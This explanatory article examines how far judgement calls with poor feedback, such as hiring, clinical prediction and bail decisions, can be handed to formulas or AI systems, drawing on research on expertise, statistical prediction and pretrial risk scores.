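# How far judgement calls with delayed, ambiguous feedback can be delegated to automated systems

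## What makes feedback on a decision poor

A judgement call is a decision that someone has to make with incomplete information and no agreed rule to settle it. In hiring, for example, a manager may have to choose between two applicants with only a test score and an hour's interview to go on for each. Doctors, judges, social workers and investors also make judgement calls, often with more at stake. Organisations have begun to hand some of these decisions to automated systems, which range from scoring formulas with a handful of variables to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

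How far a judgement call can be delegated to an automated system depends heavily on feedback, meaning what the decision-maker later learns about how good the decision was. A manager choosing between two job applicants gets little feedback. The new employee may need two years to show any real ability, their results will depend partly on colleagues and luck, and nobody will find out how the other applicant would have done.

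### Prediction and valuation

A judgement call has two parts. Prediction is working out how likely each possible result is. Valuation is working out how good or bad each result would be. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, separate them with the textbook formula for choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker picks the action x that maximises

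∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here θ is the unknown state of the world (whether the applicant is able), s is the evidence, F(θ | s) is the probability of each state given that evidence, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x in state θ. Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to work out u, which takes time and thought, whereas textbooks treat it as known. They also assume that machine learning makes F easy to estimate. They call working out u "judgment", but "valuation" is clearer because "judgment" is easily confused with "judgement call".

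One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction that might be fraudulent. The bank needs to know both the probability of fraud and the cost of each mistake. Suppose that approving a fraud costs $500, and that refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance and lost business. Refusing is then cheaper on average whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 20/(20 + 500), or about 4%. If refusing an honest customer costs $100 instead, the threshold rises to about 17%. So with a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse if that cost is $20 and approve if it is $100, even though the fraud model and the data are the same.

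More outcome data would make the 10% figure more precise, and some of it would help with estimating the costs, since a bank can count the customers who leave. But data can't settle every trade-off. After a scan, a mass in the liver might have a one in three chance of being malignant (another example from Agrawal and colleagues). Doctors could confirm that figure by following up thousands of similar scans, but they could not learn from those scans how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to catch one cancer. Two doctors who agree on every probability can still disagree about that, and nothing that later happens to the patient will prove either of them wrong.

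The 2018 model's assumption that valuation needs a human holds less well now. A system can learn to predict what a particular patient would choose, and in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) accept that generative AI supplies some of what they call judgment. But forecasting a person's preferences is still prediction, and it doesn't settle whose preferences should count when a patient, a hospital and an insurer want different things. Agrawal et al. also point out that full automation requires someone to specify the valuation before anyone has seen the case.

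### Five defects

Prediction is the part that feedback can improve, provided the feedback is sound. It often has one or more of these defects:

- Delay: the feedback arrives long after the decision, often after many further decisions. An emergency physician sees how a patient leaves the department and seldom how the patient is a year later.
- Ambiguity: the result fits both a good and a bad decision, or people dispute what it means. A patient recovers, perhaps because of the physician, perhaps because of a later treatment or the patient's own habits.
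- Missing information: some cases never yield a result. Employers find out how the people they hired turned out, and learn nothing about the ones they rejected.
- Unrepresentative samples: the results come from cases unlike the ones now awaiting a decision. A firm goes on trusting its recruitment test after the local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest applicants have vanished.
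- Decisions that change their own outcome: the decision helps to bring about the result that seems to vindicate it. Recruits with high test scores get the best mentors, do well, and make the test look better than it is.

The medical examples follow *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), and the hiring examples follow *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015).

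Missing information is easy to overlook because the information that remains looks complete. Larrick and Feiler describe a shop manager who estimates demand from past sales. When goods are left unsold, the manager knows exactly how far the order exceeded demand, but after a sell-out the manager knows only that demand exceeded stock, not by how much. Managers in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they have supply-chain training and a financial incentive to be accurate. Hogarth and colleagues list a related problem, the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager drops a new process after a bad first result and so never collects the later results that might have corrected the impression.

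### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the term wicked learning environment for a setting where feedback is missing or misleading, so people learn the wrong lesson from experience. In a kind environment, feedback is timely and accurate. Hogarth (2002) adds in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that some feedback only raises people's confidence in a mistaken belief.

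Hogarth's best-known illustration of poor feedback comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician believed the disease showed in the tongue, and went round the ward feeling patients' tongues and announcing who would fall ill. The predictions kept coming true because the physician did not wash between patients and was carrying typhoid from one mouth to the next.

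The feedback in this story was good by most ordinary standards, because it was fairly quick, hard to misread, and plentiful. More patients would only have strengthened the physician's belief. The physician could have discovered the error by leaving some patients' tongues alone, or by examining patients with clean hands for a week, and comparing the results.

Hogarth and colleagues later made the idea more exact by distinguishing the setting in which a person learns, L, from the target setting in which the person applies the lesson, T. If L and T match except for random noise, the environment is kind. If they differ systematically, it is wicked. This happens when L lacks some of the cases in T (the rejected applicants), when L includes kinds of case that have disappeared from T (the strong graduates), or when the learner's own actions have distorted L (the mentors). A very noisy kind environment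 can allow worse predictions than a mildly wicked one. But larger samples average noise away, while they may do nothing to correct a systematic mismatch. This matters for automation because one of a machine's main advantages is that it can process far more cases than a person could.

This scheme does not cover delay itself. Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, to include delayed or ambiguous feedback.

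### When experience produces skill

Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people's intuitions. Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army's psychological research unit in the 1950s and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible value, but his feeling of certainty persisted. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who typically thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, usually with success. Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for points on which they differed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered.

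On their account, intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something in memory. It amounts to skill only if the environment offers valid cues, which have a stable link to what happens next, and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice and feedback "that is both rapid and unequivocal".

A task can have high validity and still involve a good deal of uncertainty. Poker does, because good bets reliably improve a player's chances even though any one of them may lose. Predicting the price of a single share has almost no validity, because if public information predicted a rise, the price would already have risen. Good feedback cannot make up for a lack of valid cues. Larrick and Feiler use a fair coin as their example of pure unpredictability. The result of a toss is immediate and unambiguous, but nobody gets better at predicting it. Weather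 forecasters have both valid cues and good feedback, since they learn within a day whether it rained. In one study, it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had put the chance at 90%.

A person's confidence in a judgement does not show whether the two conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, so weak and repetitive evidence can leave a person very sure. An organisation deciding whether to rely on someone's judgement therefore learns more by asking what cues the work offers and what feedback the person has had than by asking how certain they are.

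Shanteau (1992) had already argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about experts' competence because they had studied different tasks. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied static ones, such as physics. Shanteau's review sorted occupations as follows.

| Expertise found | Poor performance despite experience | Both, depending on the task |
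|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The occupations where experts do well tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice, good feedback and subject matter that doesn't change much. Kahneman and Klein think mixed records, like those of nurses and auditors, are typical. An auditor, for example, may be expert on accounts receivable but weak on signs of fraud. So it makes more sense to ask about delegating a particular task than about automating a profession.

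The occupations in the middle column may be weaker candidates for automation than they seem. A machine would not have to be very good to beat poor human performance, but whatever kept court judges or personnel selectors from learning may also spoil the records a machine would learn from.

### What an algorithm needs

Kahneman and Klein did expect algorithms to outperform people in two quite different situations. Where cues are weak, a formula can detect faint regularities and apply them the same way every time, an advantage with a long record behind it in clinical work. Where cues are nearly perfect, as with automatic transport at airports, people lose through occasional lapses of attention. In both situations someone first has to build the algorithm, and they list five conditions for that:

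1. confidence that the list of variables is adequate;
2. a reliable and measurable criterion;
3. a body of similar cases;
4. benefits that justify the cost;
5. a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

They add that people must keep supervising the algorithm while it runs, although supervisors tend to become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

Poor feedback can undermine several of the conditions on this list. Ambiguity can leave the builder without a measurable criterion. Missing information reduces the number of similar cases, and does so unevenly. Delay makes changing conditions more dangerous, because a formula built on results that take ten years to come in describes the world of ten years ago. The typhoid ward is a more awkward case because it could have met every condition. It had a variable (the physician's reading of the tongue), a criterion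 (typhoid), many similar patients, a trivial cost and a stable routine. A formula fitted to the ward's records would have matched the physician's success rate for as long as the physician kept touching tongues and so spreading the disease.

### Two uses of feedback

An automated system needs feedback to learn, and the person delegating to it needs feedback to know whether to trust it. A general-purpose language model can give an opinion on a job applicant without any training on the firm's past hires. A firm with few similar cases can therefore still get answers, but it can't find out whether they are any good.

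People are bad at judging whether an adviser is reliable without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate model 67% of the time and on the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

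The questions were so hard that students who tried them beforehand averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. In some earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues review, people did adjust to an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. People are least able to do this where they most want help. The feedback that helped participants here was immediate and indisputable, and most judgement calls don't offer feedback like that.

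Feedback that comes late can mislead the person who delegates about what to fix. Working out which earlier decisions caused a later result is called the credit assignment problem, and Parakh and Feigh studied it in 26 people playing a naval strategy game (*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 2026). Each player divided five aircraft between attack and defence, made a decision every minute, and took advice from two AI agents, one for each task. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but often changed the wrong thing. They misjudged which decisions had caused the bad result and tended to blame one of the two advisers. The sample was small, all the players were video gamers, they could see a running score, and no game lasted more than seven minutes.

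## Clinicians compared with simple formulas

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had. They were still more accurate in almost every study, as Kahneman and Klein recount.

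A clinician forms an overall impression from a patient's file, while a typical formula multiplies each item in the file, such as a test score, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Meehl blamed the clinicians' poor performance partly on their neglect of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among similar patients. If 5% of such patients become violent, a clinician should start from 5% and raise the estimate after an alarming interview. A clinician who thinks only about the interview may start from a much higher figure.

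*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinicians with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) points out that the outcomes were medical and psychological, so the result may not carry over to things like weather or share prices.

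When the two tie, the formula has the advantage of costing almost nothing to run. But in the 65 studies that tied, nearly half of the total, clinicians could have made the predictions with little or no loss of accuracy.

Even the formulas that beat human judgement did not always predict well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how well psychology students at the University of Oregon would do. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect match. A formula based on an entrance test, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.38. A dean who saw similar figures objected that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula still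 explained about four times as much of the variation, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable. The committee's correlation was based on only 23 students, and there were no later ratings of the applicants it had rejected.

### Weak cues and inconsistent judges

Suppose a symptom raises the chance of relapse from 40% to 50%. A psychiatrist who has treated 20 patients with the symptom would expect to have seen about ten relapses instead of eight, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide. In the records of 1,000 such patients, the difference would be about 500 relapses instead of 400, which luck is very unlikely to produce. A formula fitted to those records gives the symptom a small weight and applies the same weight to every patient.

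People don't apply their own rules so steadily. Given the same file twice, a clinician may reach two different conclusions because of tiredness, boredom or whatever happened that morning. Psychologists measure what this costs with the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. It treats the clinician's judgement and the real outcome as two separate results of the same cues, and asks how well they line up:

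r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the outcome.
- Rₛ is consistency: how closely the clinician's judgements follow a weighted sum of the cues.
- G is knowledge: how well the clinician's weighted sum agrees with the best one.
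- C covers anything useful in the judgements that a weighted sum leaves out, such as a telling combination of symptoms or a fact that isn't among the cues.

If C is zero, a clinician with good knowledge (G = 0.9), moderately useful cues (Rₑ = 0.6) and somewhat inconsistent judgement (Rₛ = 0.7) would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. Perfect consistency alone would raise this to 0.54, while perfect knowledge alone would raise it only to 0.42. More training in what to look for would therefore help this clinician much less than a way of applying existing knowledge consistently.

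Real judges are less erratic than this on average. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model results from 78 papers covering 259 task settings, including many laboratory exercises. Average consistency was 0.80 and average accuracy was 0.55. Perfect consistency would have raised accuracy to 0.64. Judges were no more consistent in predictable settings than in noisy ones.

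### A formula that needs no outcome data

Most formulas need a record of past outcomes, which decisions with poor feedback lack. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who must judge from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so there are few outcomes to fit a formula to. Goldberg proposed fitting the formula to the psychologist's judgements instead.

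Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, a word that statisticians use for something else. The expert first judges a set of cases described by the same numerical cues, such as the number of past attempts. A statistician then uses a standard regression to find the weights that best reproduce those judgements, and the weighted sum of the cues replaces the expert. None of this requires knowing how any case turned out. The procedure keeps the expert's general policy but removes the day-to-day variation, which amounts to setting Rₛ to 1 in the lens model.

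Goldberg tested this on a task where the answers were known. Meehl had already given 29 clinical psychologists 11 personality questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists rated whether each patient was psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (an older term for milder disorders). Goldberg compared their ratings, and the predictions of a model of each psychologist, with the patients' actual diagnoses.

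| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula chosen using known diagnoses | 0.44 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the psychologists they were built from, usually by a small margin. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

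Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any single score, which should have favoured people over a weighted sum. Applying the lens equation to Goldberg's averages suggests that inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy, measured as a correlation, by about 0.07, while insight into patterns raised it by about 0.05.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them, because averaging cancels out individual lapses and keeps shared insight. A model of the pooled rating did slightly worse than the pooled rating. Pooling, though, requires every psychologist to read every file.

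Goldberg's test used patients whom clinicians had already classed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so it is weak evidence about doubtful cases. The suicide prevention centre also cannot estimate G without outcomes. If the psychologist's policy is worthless, applying it with perfect consistency won't help. A model will also copy any false belief that the experts share. A model of the typhoid physician, for example, would have given tongues the same weight as the physician did. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best judge without outcomes, because neither the most consistent psychologists nor those closest to the group average reliably had the best models.

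Later studies have mostly found that such models help. Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 35 studies, excluding any in which the judges received feedback, to keep conditions close to real professional life. The models did better overall, and whether the judges were experts or novices made no clear difference. But in one study, ten clinicians who estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests beat the models of their own judgement by more than 0.1. General practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant also did slightly better than their models, though both were scored against an expert's reading of a guideline.

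The models' advantage was larger when researchers could check the judgements against an objective outcome than when the standard was a test score or someone's opinion. This is a reason to be cautious about extending these results to decisions with ambiguous feedback, where opinion may be the only standard.

### Equal and random weights

Dawes wondered how much of the models' success came from the experts' weights. If experts know how much each cue matters, a model of an expert should beat a formula with weights picked at random. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, generated 10,000 formulas for each of five data sets. They put all the cues on a common scale and chose the size of each weight at random, but made sure each cue counted in the right direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised the prediction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

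| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
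| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights beat both throughout. So the models of the judges seem to have succeeded mainly because they used each cue consistently and in the right direction, and little because of how much weight the experts gave each one.

Weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results as long as the signs are right. If X and Y are two unrelated cues, X + 2Y gives more weight to Y and 2X + Y gives more weight to X, yet their results correlate 0.8. The correlation is higher when the cues overlap, as school grades and test scores do.

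Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in all three student comparisons. Fitted weights are unreliable when there are few cases to learn from, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict better than equal weights. The grade data had nine students per cue. Fitted weights did much better than equal weights on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per cue.

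This makes equal weights attractive when data on outcomes are scarce or arrive very late. Dawes gives the example of a university that wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers. Nobody has a good measure of that, and even with one, the university would have to wait at least 20 years after the students finished their doctorates for the results. But it can put test scores, grades and references on a common scale and add them up, if it is confident that higher values of each predict a more fulfilling career.

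Critics objected that the research had used short-term outcomes, such as first-year grades, and that longer-term outcomes might favour human judgement. Dawes answered that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that there was no reason to expect formulas' predictions to deteriorate faster than people's. His answer is plausible, but it puts the burden of proof on the critics without settling the question, because the studies did not follow anyone for 20 years.

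Even given Dawes's results, people still have the important job of choosing the cues and describing them accurately. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But the doctors had also recorded individual features of each sample, and a formula that combined those features did predict survival, so they had observed useful information but hadn't combined it well in their overall ratings.

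### What experts see

Gary Klein's research is the best evidence for the other side. Fire commanders usually considered a single plan, which surprised Klein and his colleagues, who had expected them to compare two. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision, because the plan comes to mind when the commander recognises the type of fire. A commander who foresees a problem with the plan adjusts it, and moves on to another only if no adjustment would fix the problem. Researchers have since found that military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations decide in the same way.

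A weighted sum would be of little use to a commander in a burning building. It needs a list of cues and somebody to measure them, and it can only score plans that somebody has already thought of. Most of the commander's work is recognising when the building is about to collapse and thinking of a way to get people out.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a premature baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. In a 1993 study described by Kahneman and Klein, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses in detail about specific incidents and listed the signs the nurses had been using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work confirmed the findings at a second hospital and turned them into a training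 programme.

Breaking a case down into a list of features can also make an expert's judgement worse. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the features visible in the photographs, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with it than with the photograph alone.

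Klein's tradition mostly compares experts with less skilled colleagues, while Meehl's compares them with a formula, so these findings contradict Meehl's less directly than they seem to. A nurse could outperform every novice on the ward and still do worse than a formula that used the same signs. But somebody could have built that formula only after the interviews with nurses had produced the list of signs. A statistician who relied on adult medicine would also have given some of the signs the wrong direction, an error that was ruled out in Dawes's formulas, where only the sizes of the weights were random.

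### Broken legs

Meehl gave a well-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that this one will probably keep the professor at home.

Clinicians who overrule a formula often believe they have found a broken leg. The lens model gives a rough estimate of how much extra knowledge they would need for overruling it to help. The clinician in the earlier example scored 0.38, and a consistent model of the same clinician scored 0.54. To close that gap using information outside the model, the clinician would need a C of about 0.28, compared with an average of 0.05 in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection.

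That average slightly understates what clinicians can do, because in most of the studies they saw only the cues that the researchers gave them and could not notice anything else, such as a broken leg. Where judges had to find the cues themselves, average C was 0.13, which suggests that they were picking up useful information that the researchers had missed. That is still well below the 0.28 needed in the example, though the C needed is lower when the formula's own cues are poor. If predictability in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.6, a C of about 0.12 would be enough. A formula built on weak cues is therefore easier to beat for someone who knows something more, but clinicians won in only 8 of 136 studies, which suggests that this is uncommon.

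Here too, a correlation over hundreds of patients hardly changes when a clinician corrects one patient's badly wrong prediction, even if that case matters more than all the small errors combined.

A clinician who overrules a formula may catch some of its errors, but the policy is worthwhile only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. For example, a formula might make a yes-or-no prediction for 100 patients and get 75 right. If a clinician reverses ten of its predictions at random, on average 7.5 right answers become wrong and 2.5 wrong ones become right, which leaves 70 correct. To avoid lowering accuracy, the clinician has to choose cases in which the formula is wrong at least half the time. An override based on a broken leg easily meets that standard, but one based on a vague feeling that the patient is different may not.

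Clinicians can't rely on memory to tell which kind of exception they have been making, since a striking success is easier to recall than a run of small mistakes. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of a clinician who had done better. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and later check them all. A hospital that lets its staff overrule a formula would also need to record the formula's prediction and follow up the patient whichever prediction the staff acted on.

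## Bail decisions, where outcomes are seen only for people released

A hospital can follow up its patients whichever prediction it acted on, but a court deciding on bail can check its predictions only for the defendants it releases. After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home until the case is over or waits in jail. Some defendants go home on a promise to return and others on conditions such as regular check-ins. A judge may also demand money as a guarantee, and many people who can't pay stay in jail. The judge decides largely by predicting whether the defendant, if released, would come back to court and stay out of trouble.

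By 2019, nearly two-thirds of US jurisdictions had a statistical score to help courts with that prediction, according to a survey cited in Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

### What the records leave out

A defendant held in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a burglary, so nobody learns whether that person would have done either if released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or "label".

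Suppose 100 defendants look alike on file, with the same age, charge and history of missed hearings. Judges release 60 of them, and six (10%) fail to appear. The other 40 stay in jail. If 30% of those 40 would have missed their hearings, releasing all 100 would have led to 18 missed hearings, a rate of 18%. But the court has outcomes only for the 60 it released, so a model trained on its records will estimate a 10% risk for the next such defendant. If the court then releases everyone with an estimated risk below 15%, it will release the whole group and get nearly twice as many missed hearings as the model predicted.

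Suppose judges release 60 of 100 defendants whose files look alike, and 6 of the 60 fail to appear in court. If the judges knew nothing useful beyond the file, the 40 they detained would have failed to appear at the same rate, and 10% would be the right estimate for the whole group. The estimate can be wrong if the judges acted on something useful that isn't in the file, such as a relative's offer to drive the defendant to court. The records look the same in both cases. On their own, they show only that the true rate lies between 6% (if none of the 40 would have failed to appear) and 46% (if all of them would have), and more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

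*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify. Some are more plausible than others, and economists have based fairly plausible ones on how courts assign cases.

### Lenient and strict judges

In many cities a case goes to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of defendants. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this similarity to compare judges with an algorithm in New York City.

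1. Train a model on the records of released defendants to predict who will fail to appear.
2. Rank the judges by the share of defendants they release.
3. Take the cases of the most lenient judges, who released most of their defendants and so left few outcomes missing.
4. Among the people those judges released, have the model "detain" the riskiest until the release rate falls to that of a stricter group of judges.
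5. Compare the failures that remain with the failures among the stricter judges' defendants.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and strict judges release 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The strict judges avoid four failures by detaining ten more people. The model picks ten of the lenient judges' 90 to detain. If seven of those ten failed to appear, the model would have avoided seven failures with the same number of extra detentions. Every outcome is on record because the model only detains people whom a judge had released.

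The method can test extra detentions, but not the release of someone whom even a lenient judge kept in jail. The study's best-known estimates involve both kinds of change. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime (mainly failure to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulated algorithm could release people whom the judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. This kind of estimate was wrong in the example of the 100 defendants, and the figures depend on the assumption that judges' extra knowledge made little difference.

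The comparison also assumes that judges cared only about the outcome the model predicts. New York law required them to consider only the risk of flight, but a judge may also worry about violence or racial disparities. If a judge jails someone who would certainly have come to court, because the person seems likely to hurt a partner, the comparison could mistake a difference in values for an error in prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and also reduce racial disparities. Their check works well for goals that can be measured from court records, but not for a goal like sparing the parents of small children if the records don't mention children.

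Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 study reached the more modest conclusion that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

Poor feedback may be part of the reason algorithms can predict reoffending better than people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Algorithms did better in three of the four datasets, and their lead was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether they had been right. Judges also have to wait to learn whether the people they release reoffend, and they never learn whether the people they jail would have done so if released.

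### Scores in use

These studies estimated what would happen if an algorithm made the decision. In real courts, a judge receives the score and can ignore it, so it can reduce crime or jailing only if it changes the judge's decisions.

Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Years later, Stevenson wrote in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that there was still virtually no evidence on what such scores do in practice, and used Kentucky's records to provide some. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and arrests of released defendants also increased. A comparison over time can't fully separate the effects of the scores from those of other changes in the law. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more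 than half of an early gain had disappeared by 2016, but also that judges had by then been given more leeway to disregard the tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who studied both Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the scores.

Judges may use a score for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received a recommendation based on the score in only some cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions themselves stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This may be because a judge who followed the official advice takes less of the blame when a released defendant commits a crime.

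Elections seem to create a similar pressure, but towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab led a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This widely used tool turns nine facts about a defendant's history into a score for failure to appear, a score for new crime and a warning about violence (MDRC, *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*). For two and a half years, half of all eligible defendants had an assessment at their first court appearance and the other half did not (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization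 on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the trial to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

Randomising which cases get the assessment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so a systematic difference between their results must come from the assessment. It doesn't reveal what jailed defendants would have done if released. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and following them in every case would have produced worse classifications than the human decisions did.

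One of the county's cases also shows that whether a release looks right can depend on when someone checks. A court commissioner considered a man with several misdemeanour charges and one earlier missed hearing, and found the decision close. The tool recommended release without conditions, and the commissioner agreed. Two months later the man came to court with no new offences, and the release looked right. PBS Wisconsin reported that a little over two months after that, he broke his promise to return for sentencing.

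Results were more favourable in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the research organisation MDRC studied more than 60,000 people. After the county adopted the same tool in 2014, judges required money bail less often and released more people, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime, according to *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* by Arnold Ventures, which designed the tool. The county changed other policies along with it, so the tool's own effect is unclear. Overall, the review *Man and machine* (2026) finds at most modest effects on judges' real decisions.

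### Judges who improve on the score

Small effects are unsurprising if judges often overrule the tool. A federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations to release as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. These overrides would help if judges were spotting exceptions the tool missed, like the professor's broken leg.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The judges overruled 12% of an algorithmic tool's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them.

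A judge may overrule a tool simply because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To set this aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(tool)

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed a hearing or were arrested again. M(tool) is what that share would have been if the tool had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Δ is the difference, M(judge) minus M(tool). A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's ranking is worse than the tool's.

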